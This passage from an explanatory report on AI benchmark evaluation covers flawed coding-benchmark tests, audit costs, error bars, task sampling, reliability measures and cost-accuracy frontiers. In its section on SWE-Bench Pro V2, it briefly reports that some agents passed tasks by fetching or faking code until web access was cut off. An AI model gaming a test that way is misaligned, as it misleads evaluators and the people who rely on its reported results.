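Independent checks largely support OpenAI's conclusion. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, gave each task's description and tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted the tests as too strict only if both answers were no. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It then flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%).

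The 4% comes from clear cases in Verified, so it may be higher for borderline tasks or for Pro. But Aggarwal and Hu also tested their flags on Verified by running code. They had a model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed only the tests for the new behavior, and 61% now passed. Looser tests let through more correct and incorrect fixes alike, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed. The gap is good evidence that many flagged tests had rejected correct work.

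If all the newly passing fixes were correct, the top 30 entries would each gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 points, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper limits, because a fix can pass the looser test and still be wrong. But they show that unfair tests don't lower every score equally, so the ranking may be wrong as well as the percentages.

In October, Scale AI and Reflection AI published a revised benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. The two figures cover different things, because more than half of the 480 changes concerned the grading setup, such as running only the relevant tests, or fixed no defect at all. Another 190 tasks had unstated requirements, contradictions between description and tests, or tests that were too weak.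 These problems are close to OpenAI's categories and affect 26% of the benchmark, slightly below the lower of OpenAI's two counts.

In one of the repaired tasks, a program has to list the applications on a Mac. Models followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". None of the setups tried on the original version solved the task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the description said to drop ".app".

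On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. This suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the strongest models' earlier failures. But the repairs also made some tasks easier, because many of them spell out exactly what the tests check. After some agents passed by fetching or faking code, Dan and colleagues cut off web access and graded each fix in a clean copy of the environment. They still couldn't stop models from remembering fixes that were public before the models were trained.

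### What an audit costs

Reviewing every task by hand is expensive. If each review takes an hour at $100, having three engineers review each of the 1,699 tasks in the original filtering would have cost about $510,000. Six reviews of each of the 138 hard tasks would cost about $83,000, and five reviews of each of the 286 flagged Pro tasks would cost $143,000. The actual costs depend on how long the reviews took, but few benchmark builders could afford anything close to these amounts.

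Running Aggarwal and Hu's two judges on 1,343 tasks cost $94, or 7 cents a task. Checking all of Verified this way would cost about $35, less than 5% of the cost of running one leading model on it. At that price, developers have little excuse for publishing a new coding benchmark without such a check.

People still need to check what AI reviewers find. Dan and colleagues used AI to flag 200 tasks, and engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them, most often where the AI claimed that the description gave away the solution. The 23 engineers worked for 404 hours in total, which would cost about $40,000 at $100 an hour. AI reviewers also miss faults. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of AI reviewers missed 22% of the Pro tasks known to be too strict. OpenAI's agents, with a researcher's review, named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of Pro's tasks, while the engineers named them in 9.4%.

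Reading failed attempts helps to find faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's description, tests and original fix. They then ran strong agents on every task and had a model judge whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The second step found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed, because some faults are hard to spot until a strong agent submits sensible work and fails. Running the agents costs much more than only reading the tasks, but an evaluator who has run the models already has the failed attempts.

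People are also needed to check the repairs. Scale AI had a second engineer solve each task using only the rewritten description. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor its fix, and Scale AI kept the rewrite only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This check catches repairs that make sense only to the person who wrote them, and it would work for any benchmark with program tests.

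### Which coding benchmarks developers use now

Developers kept reporting the old benchmarks for a while, with warnings. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score on Pro with a note about evidence of memorization. Anthropic included a similar footnote covering Verified, Pro and a multilingual version when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies also reported results on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect.

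Later comparisons use several newer benchmarks. Artificial Analysis adopted DeepSWE, as described above. In October, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported its new benchmark alongside DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the earlier version of FrontierCode. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, so models still have plenty of room to improve on it. The strongest models are close to saturating Pro V2, but scores on a separate set of 51 of its hardest tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

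The newer benchmarks need auditing too. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have descriptions that leave a requirement unclear, while *SWEPatchTest* (2026) kept 110 of the 113 after an AI-led review of test quality. These results are compatible because *TestJack* looks for unstated requirements that most passing solutions ignore, and the official tests may not check those at all. An unclear description makes the grade wrong only if the tests enforce one reading of it. The *SWEPatchTest* review kept only 461 of the original Pro's 731 tasks, so DeepSWE is much cleaner by that standard.

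Some of the new benchmarks also change the grader. FrontierCode uses a list of weighted criteria and gives a solution zero if it fails any essential criterion. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses an agent that follows instructions from experts to write tests for each submitted solution. This could solve the problem of the helper function with the wrong name, because the tests would use the name in the solution. But two solutions to the same task may then face different tests, and the agent can make mistakes when writing them. Its builders therefore need to measure its error rate against human grades, as with any other model judge.

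## Deciding how many tasks and repeated runs to pay for

Even if the tasks are secret and the grader never makes a mistake, a score depends partly on luck. A different set of 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different percentage, and so would a second run of the same 500. More tasks and more runs reduce the effect of luck, but they cost money. An evaluator can estimate beforehand how much more certain the score will be for a given budget.

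Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks that nobody has written. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool, and the standard error shows how far off the estimate is likely to be. If p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks:

> standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

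If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Because the number of tasks is under the square root, halving the width of the interval requires four times as many tasks.

The larger pool of tasks is hypothetical, and benchmark builders usually collect whatever tasks they can get rather than sampling at random. The standard error also covers only chance variation from sampling. It can be tiny even if a benchmark's answers have leaked or a third of its tasks are broken.

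The usual standard error formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. An agent that solves 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), suits benchmarks with thousands of examples but not those with fewer than a few hundred. They report that on small benchmarks, CLT-based methods usually make a score look far more certain than it is. This matters for agents because CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and the airline part of τ-bench has 50.

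### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose a second model solves 82% of the 500 tasks. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is:

> √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.5 points

The 2-point gap is only 0.8 standard errors, and evaluators usually want at least 1.96 before they rule out chance.

A paired comparison makes better use of the same data. Both models faced the same tasks and probably found the same ones hard, so the evaluator can look only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the second model alone solved 30 tasks and the first model alone solved 20. Counting these as +1 and −1, and the other 450 tasks as 0, the average difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is smaller:

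> √((50 ÷ 500 − 0.02²) ÷ 500) ≈ 1.4 points

The gap is now 1.4 standard errors. It could still easily be due to chance, but the comparison is much more precise and costs nothing extra. Readers need the results for each task to make this comparison, so two published percentages aren't enough.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, it is:

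> tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference ÷ gap²

In this example the variance is 0.0996 and the gap is 0.02, so the evaluator needs about 1,950 tasks. An evaluator who treated the scores as separate samples would need about 6,000. With only 500 tasks, even the paired comparison would detect a real 2-point gap less than a third of the time.

The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two models get different results on the same task, which was 10% of the time in this example.

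| Real gap | Tasks needed if results differ on 10% of tasks | Tasks needed if results differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect a gap of about 3 points under reasonable assumptions. Few agent benchmarks are that large, mainly because tasks are expensive to write. At SWE-bench Verified's cost per task, running two models on 1,950 tasks would cost about $5,600 to $7,300. Writing and checking the 1,450 tasks needed beyond its existing 500 would cost $435,000, at $300 each.

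Most evaluators therefore have to take the number of tasks as given and work out the smallest gap between two models they could detect. With 500 tasks and results that differ on 10% of them, that gap is about 4 points. The test doesn't need to detect a 2-point improvement if the buyer wouldn't pay more for it.

### Related tasks and repeated attempts

These formulas assume that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same thing. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller proposes treating each passage as a cluster and accounting for correlations within clusters when calculating the standard error. For one of Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision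 as 1,030 independent ones would. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Coding benchmarks probably have the same problem, since the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. An evaluator who ignores this may be too confident about how a model would do on other projects.

A model can also get a different result on the same task each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several causes: the random choice of words, differences in how hardware carries out calculations, changes in the environment an agent works in, and the evaluation procedure itself. Miller separates this variation from the variation between tasks. If the model makes K attempts at each task:

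> variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts ÷ K) ÷ n

Repeating tasks reduces only the variance between attempts at the same task. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, that variance averages 1/6, and the variance between tasks is 1/12. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Running four times as many tasks once each would cut it by three-quarters and cost the same as making four attempts per task.

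It is therefore better to spend money on new tasks than on repeated runs, but repeats can still help a lot when no new tasks are available. In Miller's example of a benchmark with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest difference between two models that can be reliably detected from 13.2 points to 7.5. The evaluator has to average the attempts at each question first, because ten answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

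Miller advises against trying to remove the variation, as some evaluators do, by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread, a model at zero temperature always gives its likelier answer, so each question is always right or always wrong. The score is as uncertain as with one attempt per question at the normal setting, and repeats no longer reduce that uncertainty. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from one-third to 1, the model scores 67% on average at the normal setting and 75% at zero.

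### Cutting question-and-answer tests

Many evaluators would rather run fewer tasks. Question-and-answer benchmarks have many more examples than they need to rank models. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 37 models on the 16 core parts of HELM, which contain about 65,000 examples, and found that the ranking hardly changed with a tenth of the examples.

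The Flash-HELM method first estimates a new model's rank from a few examples, then tests it on more only if it is near the top, where people care most about exact ranks. This cut computation by a factor of up to 200, with small changes in the ranking.

The cut did so little harm partly because the full benchmark wasn't very precise either. Models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues drew a different sample of examples, even one as large as the original. They concluded that "discussing the top model is pointless" on HELM as it stood. A quarter of the computing was enough to keep the error rate below 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth for models much further apart.

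Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing examples from every part of HELM did little damage, but that a different choice of parts could easily change which model won. Dropping whole parts to save money is therefore a bad idea, although it is simpler.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, choose the examples more carefully, using item response theory. Exam boards use this theory to work out how hard each question is and how able each student is. For language models, it estimates the chance of a right answer as:

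> 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a·θ − b)))

Here θ describes the model's abilities, a describes which abilities the question requires, and b is the question's difficulty. The team estimates a and b from the results of models that have already taken the whole test. It then sorts the questions into groups with similar values and picks one question to represent each group. A new model answers only those questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. The fitted formula can also predict how the model would do on the questions it was not given.

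With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the best version of this method estimated new models' scores to within 1.9 points on average. Much of this reduction in questions comes from MMLU's size, since a random sample of 400 would be about as accurate for a model that scores about 65%. An average error of 1.9 points is too large to distinguish two models whose scores are 2 points apart.

### Choosing tasks for agents

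Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule for evaluating agents, which is to run only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't help rank them. In item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p, the chance of solving the task, is 50%.

On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The rank correlation between agents' results on the remaining tasks and their full results (1 for identical rankings) averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, while it fell to 0.54 for some random selections of the same size. Using only the hardest tasks did much worse, because most agents failed all of them.

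These cuts make an evaluation roughly 2 to 3 times cheaper. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a range of 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for question-and-answer tests. Most of this difference is probably due to the benchmarks' original sizes. HELM had tens of thousands of examples, far more than a ranking needs, while the agent benchmarks had between 45 and 307 tasks.

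The rule also needs full results from five to ten agents before it can start, and about 15 for stable rankings. It doesn't work on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks are in the middle range.

Tasks that are good for ranking agents can be bad for estimating their scores. Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from the reduced set. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) show why in *Evaluating More with Less*, which compares ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks to estimate an agent's score on the full benchmark. One method, category partition, groups tasks by features such as project, subject and length, then takes one from each category in turn. Another, adapted from Ndzomga's rule, takes the tasks that other agents solved closest to half the time. The table gives the median error in percentage points.

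| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random choice | Category partition | Middling difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 of 500 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 122 of 607 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Online Mind2Web | 48 of 240 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| GAIA | 33 of 164 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| USACO | 62 of 307 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| τ-bench airline | 10 of 50 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9 of 45 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 31.1 |

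In the study's most striking example, category partition cut the cost of evaluating GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47, and the estimated score was 0.8 points off. The median error of 1.8 points is a better guide to what an evaluator can expect on that benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, the same method was off by 13.8 points.

Category partition always picks the same tasks, so one lucky or unlucky selection affects its results for every agent on a benchmark. The figures for random choice are averages over 100 selections. Some of category partition's good and bad results may therefore be luck, although it beat random choice overall by a statistically significant margin.

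A random sample spread across projects or subjects seems the safest default for estimating a score, since it needs no earlier results and the evaluator can calculate its standard error. The smallest benchmarks are better run in full, because a fifth of their tasks is only nine or ten, too few for any method to give a reliable estimate.

### Stopping attempts early

Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict an agent's success, which reduces the cost of each attempt rather than the number of tasks. In one example, an agent made its only change to the code at step 23 of 45 and spent the remaining steps checking it. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same result for about half the cost.

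On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average, and 13 of the 16 agents kept their exact rank. On the other two benchmarks, 59% to 70% of agents kept theirs. The evaluator can choose how confident the predictor must be before it stops an attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 75% instead of 95% would save 63% of the steps but change scores by 4.1 points on average.

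The errors affect some agents more than others. On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, predictions of success were too unreliable, so Shi and colleagues used only predictions of failure for the rankings. Every mistake therefore turns a success into a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold lost 4.6 points on TerminalBench, while the average agent lost about 2. A new model that is unusually good at recovering from a bad start could lose even more, even though evaluators would especially want to detect that improvement.

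Early stopping seems well suited to a team that is adjusting its own agent and running the same benchmark dozens of times. For a published score, a point or two of extra error is a lot to accept in order to save a quarter of the steps.

### Close rivals, new models and rare failures

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied how soon a partial run can show which of two agents will finish ahead. Huang replayed completed benchmarks with the tasks in different orders. At each point the evaluator could decide for or against an agent or leave the comparison open. A partial run counted as enough if it met three conditions:

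- Wrong decisions were rare, at no more than 5% for either kind of mistake.
- The tasks covered each project or subject in proportion, with at most 5% exceptions.
- No more than 25% of comparisons stayed open.

AppWorld, where agents operate apps, needed only 15% of its tasks, and τ-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same family, even 95% wasn't enough. The τ-bench figure is the least reliable because it comes from only four agents.

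On SWE-bench Verified, the partial runs were usually inconclusive but seldom wrong. After a quarter of the tasks, 94% of comparisons were still undecided, partly because Huang's main test requires identifying the exact winner, even if two agents finish one task apart. A lead that small on the full benchmark is little better than chance for telling which agent is better, so it makes little sense to pay for 90% of the tasks to reproduce it. Deciding whether one agent led by more than 10 points took only 35% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite. It still took 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which Huang links to differences between that benchmark's tasks and projects.

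Running the cheapest tasks first gave poor results. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% of the full price, but it never covered the three subjects properly and missed both leads of more than 10 points. Cheap tasks tend to be short, and an agent that does well on them may not do well on the rest.

Any method that relies on earlier results works less well for new kinds of model. Ndzomga found that the selected tasks became less suitable as new agents arrived, and recommends a full run after any large jump in ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly that games chosen for their middling difficulty in July would have been useless for ranking the best agents in September. A new scaffold can have a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues tested their predictor on scaffolds that were new to it, it cut the number of steps on TerminalBench by 18% instead of 25%, with about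 the same error in the scores. Maia Polo and colleagues also see a risk in models trained for a single subject, because success on one question may no longer predict success on the others in its group.

Small tests also miss rare failures. If an agent deletes a customer's data in an average of one task out of 200, a test of 100 tasks has a 61% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 500 has an 8% chance. If no such failure appears in n tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or 3% after 100 tasks. Stopping attempts early makes this worse, because the test can't show failures that would have happened later in the attempt.

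An evaluator looking for failures should choose tasks differently from one estimating a score. Asgari and colleagues had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed 53% of these, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. This gives developers nearly twice as many failures to study for the same number of attempts, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of ordinary performance.

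### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent with an average score of 60% may always solve the same 60% of tasks, or it may have a 60% chance of solving each task. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the agent, and evaluators can detect it only by running each task more than once.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a customer service agent has to get every customer's request right. Pass@k makes more sense for writing code, where a program can test several versions and keep one that works.

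If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
>
> pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, 8 attempts form 28 possible pairs. If an agent succeeds in 6 of the 8, both attempts succeed in 15 pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

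On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 60% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be less than 2% (0.6⁸), so the tasks must differ in how reliably the agent solves them. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others would produce almost exactly these results. A company could let such an agent handle the tasks it always solved and leave the rest to people, as long as the company could identify those tasks in advance.

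Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, played by GPT-4, which words the request differently each time. That seems fair, since real customers do the same. A more serious problem is that pass^k favors the do-nothing agent. This agent passes the same 38% of the airline tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%, while GPT-4o's pass^8 can't be higher than the 35% it scored on one attempt.

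Models newer than GPT-4o are also inconsistent across repeated runs. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work in software products and gives no credit for partly finished tasks. Kimi K3 averaged 73.8% over three attempts. It completed 87.6% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and 58.8% all three times (pass^3). GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 83.0% and a pass^3 of 57.6%. Kimi K3 led by 4.6 points on pass@3 but only 1.2 points on pass^3, so the choice of measure can decide whether a model seems clearly better.

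*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, proposes twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. According to the EvalEval survey, the paper found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper dates from February, before the strongest current models, so someone should repeat its measurements on them.

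### Paying for repeated runs

Running every task eight times instead of once would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation from about $9,500 to $76,000. The leaderboard's organizers have paused testing new models to work on reliability.

An evaluator could measure reliability more cheaply by running every task once and then running a random fifth of them seven more times. For the leaderboard, this would cost about $96,000. On GAIA, only 33 tasks would be repeated, and a pass^8 of 25% would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 60% to 25%, but not to rank agents with similar reliability.

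An evaluator who wants only pass^8 can also stop repeating a task after its first failure without changing the result, because that task can no longer count as solved on all eight attempts. For the agent in the example above, which always solves a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance on the others, the average number of attempts per task would fall from 8 to about 3.4. If the leaderboard's agents behaved the same way, the bill would fall from $320,000 to about $140,000. The saving is largest for unreliable agents, and there is none for an agent that never fails.

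## Comparing models that spend different amounts

Extra attempts can measure an agent's reliability, but they can also raise its score. On *E-Bench*, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded raised Kimi K3's score by almost 14 points. If its developer reported the higher score beside a rival's single-attempt score, readers would credit the model with a lead that came partly from spending three times as much.

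### How spending raises a score

Letting a model reason for longer is the simplest way to raise its score. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tests many models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% without extended reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. With up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, it scored 77% and took almost nine times as long. With up to 64,000 tokens, it took even longer and still scored 77%.

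Among the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed, halving the error rate typically made a model 2 to 6 times slower. These models are old, but newer ones can show the same diminishing returns. In one comparison in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, raising reasoning effort to "high" added 0.2 percentage points to the score, 49% to the time and 72% to the cost.

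A developer can also run several attempts and choose among them. If a program can test each answer, one correct answer in ten attempts is enough. Without such a test, the developer can choose the most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three attempts is right about 78% of the time, at three times the price. But if the model is right only 30% of the time and keeps making the same mistake, voting lowers its chance of being right to about 22%.

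McFadyen and colleagues tested models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The share of good answers rose by about 14 points when they counted a model's best submission instead of its first. But without feedback, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting only the last submission, which a patient would probably have acted on, would have given a lower score.

Better tools, better scaffolds and more information for the agent also raise scores. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), coding agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models. The information they received affected the results more than the time limit or model size did, and it also lowered the cost. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

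*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that unless budgets are disclosed and matched, nobody can tell whether a new method is better than the old one or just had a larger budget. *AI Agents That Matter* gave an early example in 2024 when it found, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, that simple agents beat three elaborate designs on HumanEval at a fiftieth of the cost. *DeltaSelect* (2026) also credits the 2024 paper with showing that repeated sampling can distort comparisons between agent designs.

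In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), 11 agents became more reliable after developers used automatic methods to improve them. Eight of these agents also cost more to run, so the extra spending may explain their gains. The other three, all working on coding tasks, became more reliable and cheaper, which is much better evidence of an improved design.

### Drawing a cost-accuracy frontier

A cost-accuracy frontier shows which agents are worth considering at each price. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* compares agents across six benchmarks and reports the average cost per task. The table lists the leaderboard's top five systems from cheapest to most expensive.

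| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | On the frontier? | Still there if buyers can mix agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | No | No |
| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | Yes | Yes |

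To draw the frontier, the evaluator keeps each agent on the list that scores higher than every cheaper one. The second agent drops out because it costs almost six times as much as the first for the same score.

A buyer can also split the work between two agents at random. Sending 47% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and the rest to the Gemini agent would cost about $4.39 a task, the same as Smolagents, and solve about 67% of tasks, one percentage point more than Smolagents. For this reason, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) draws straight lines between the best agents and leaves out any agent that falls below them.

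HAL starts its frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy because a buyer can always choose to use no agent. The first agent on the frontier is the one with the lowest cost per solved task. On an ordinary frontier, the cheapest agent is always included, even if it solves almost no tasks.

The Open Agent Leaderboard is built with Exgentic, the same team's open framework for testing agents. The EvalEval survey reports that tests with Exgentic cost $22,000 in total and showed a 33-fold difference in cost between configurations on the same tasks. The survey treats this difference as evidence of how much the scaffold matters, but the configurations also used different models. In the table, the cost varies by a factor of up to 2.3 between scaffolds around Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 5.7 between models inside one scaffold.

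Failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones in the same tests, so an agent that fails often can be expensive even if its model is cheap.

### Costs and scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In HAL's results, the most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier in seven. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it.

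The best-known comparison comes from Online Mind2Web, a benchmark in which agents carry out 300 tasks on websites. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold solved 40% of them for $1,577, while GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold solved 42% for $171. Each solved task cost about $13.10 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $1.40 with GPT-5.

The two-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points if the scores are treated as separate samples. The ninefold difference in cost doesn't show which scaffold is cheaper, because the models differed too. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, so neither scaffold was better for every model.

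The $1,577 also needs checking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated HAL's costs from its token records. Most published costs were about right, but in two runs with Anthropic's models the records seem to have counted cached tokens twice. One of those runs had a published cost of $489 and a recalculated cost of $42. An error of that size would be enough to explain the whole ninefold difference, and the seven benchmarks in the paper's main analysis don't include Online Mind2Web.

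Old prices also cause errors. HAL listed 16 runs of o3 at five times the later rates. The EvalEval survey cites a GAIA run in which o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. If the o3 run was one of those 16, it would cost about $566 at the later rates, making it cheaper than the other agent's run but still much less accurate.

Many of the gains along HAL's frontiers are also too small to rule out chance. On seven benchmarks, Srinivasan and Menzies compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On a 48-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the best run cost $171 and solved seven more tasks than a run that cost $34. Even this gap of 14.6 points was not significant after they corrected for making many comparisons.

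Forty-eight tasks are too few to tell whether the two agents are equally good. If the more expensive agent's lead is real, the extra $137 bought seven more repairs, at about $20 each. A team that values a repair at $500 should probably test both agents on more tasks before choosing the cheaper one.

An evaluator choosing one agent from many can save money with successive halving. They spend a little on every candidate, drop the lower-scoring half, and repeat with the rest. When Srinivasan and Menzies replayed HAL's records this way, they reached their target for $354, compared with $5,400 for running all 34 candidates in full. The target was fairly easy to meet, since the method had to succeed only 80% of the time, and success meant picking an affordable agent that was indistinguishable from the best affordable one in the full results. The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew each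 task's cost in advance.

Running only tasks of medium difficulty, as in Ndzomga's rule, can bias a cost estimate. On SWE-bench, the hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt and the medium ones $2.59. Using only the medium tasks would underestimate the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%, so it is better to estimate costs from a separate random sample.

HAL also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. HAL reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this is an overstatement because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would show equal or lower accuracy by chance.

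These results are therefore weak evidence that more reasoning hurts performance, but they show that it often produced no visible improvement. The models are also old, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, reasoning clearly helped GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness.

### Why scores get cheaper while the best models cost more

Gundlach and colleagues studied how the price of running three benchmarks changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of practice problems for AIME, an American mathematics contest. The researchers took the cheapest provider's token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. When a model's price changed, they added a new data point. They had 138 points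 from 93 models for GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

> log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Here β₂ measures how the price of a given score changes over time. The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which gives more weight to gains near 100%, so rising from 98% to 99% counts about as much as rising from 50% to 67%. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

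| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval | Share of progress that went with higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| AIME problems | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 19% |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the fall in prices as 5- to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench estimate is very uncertain because its interval starts at 0.7, which means prices may have risen. The falls were smaller when the team included every model, at 3.8-fold for GPQA-Diamond, 7.0-fold for AIME and 1.6-fold for SWE-bench Verified.

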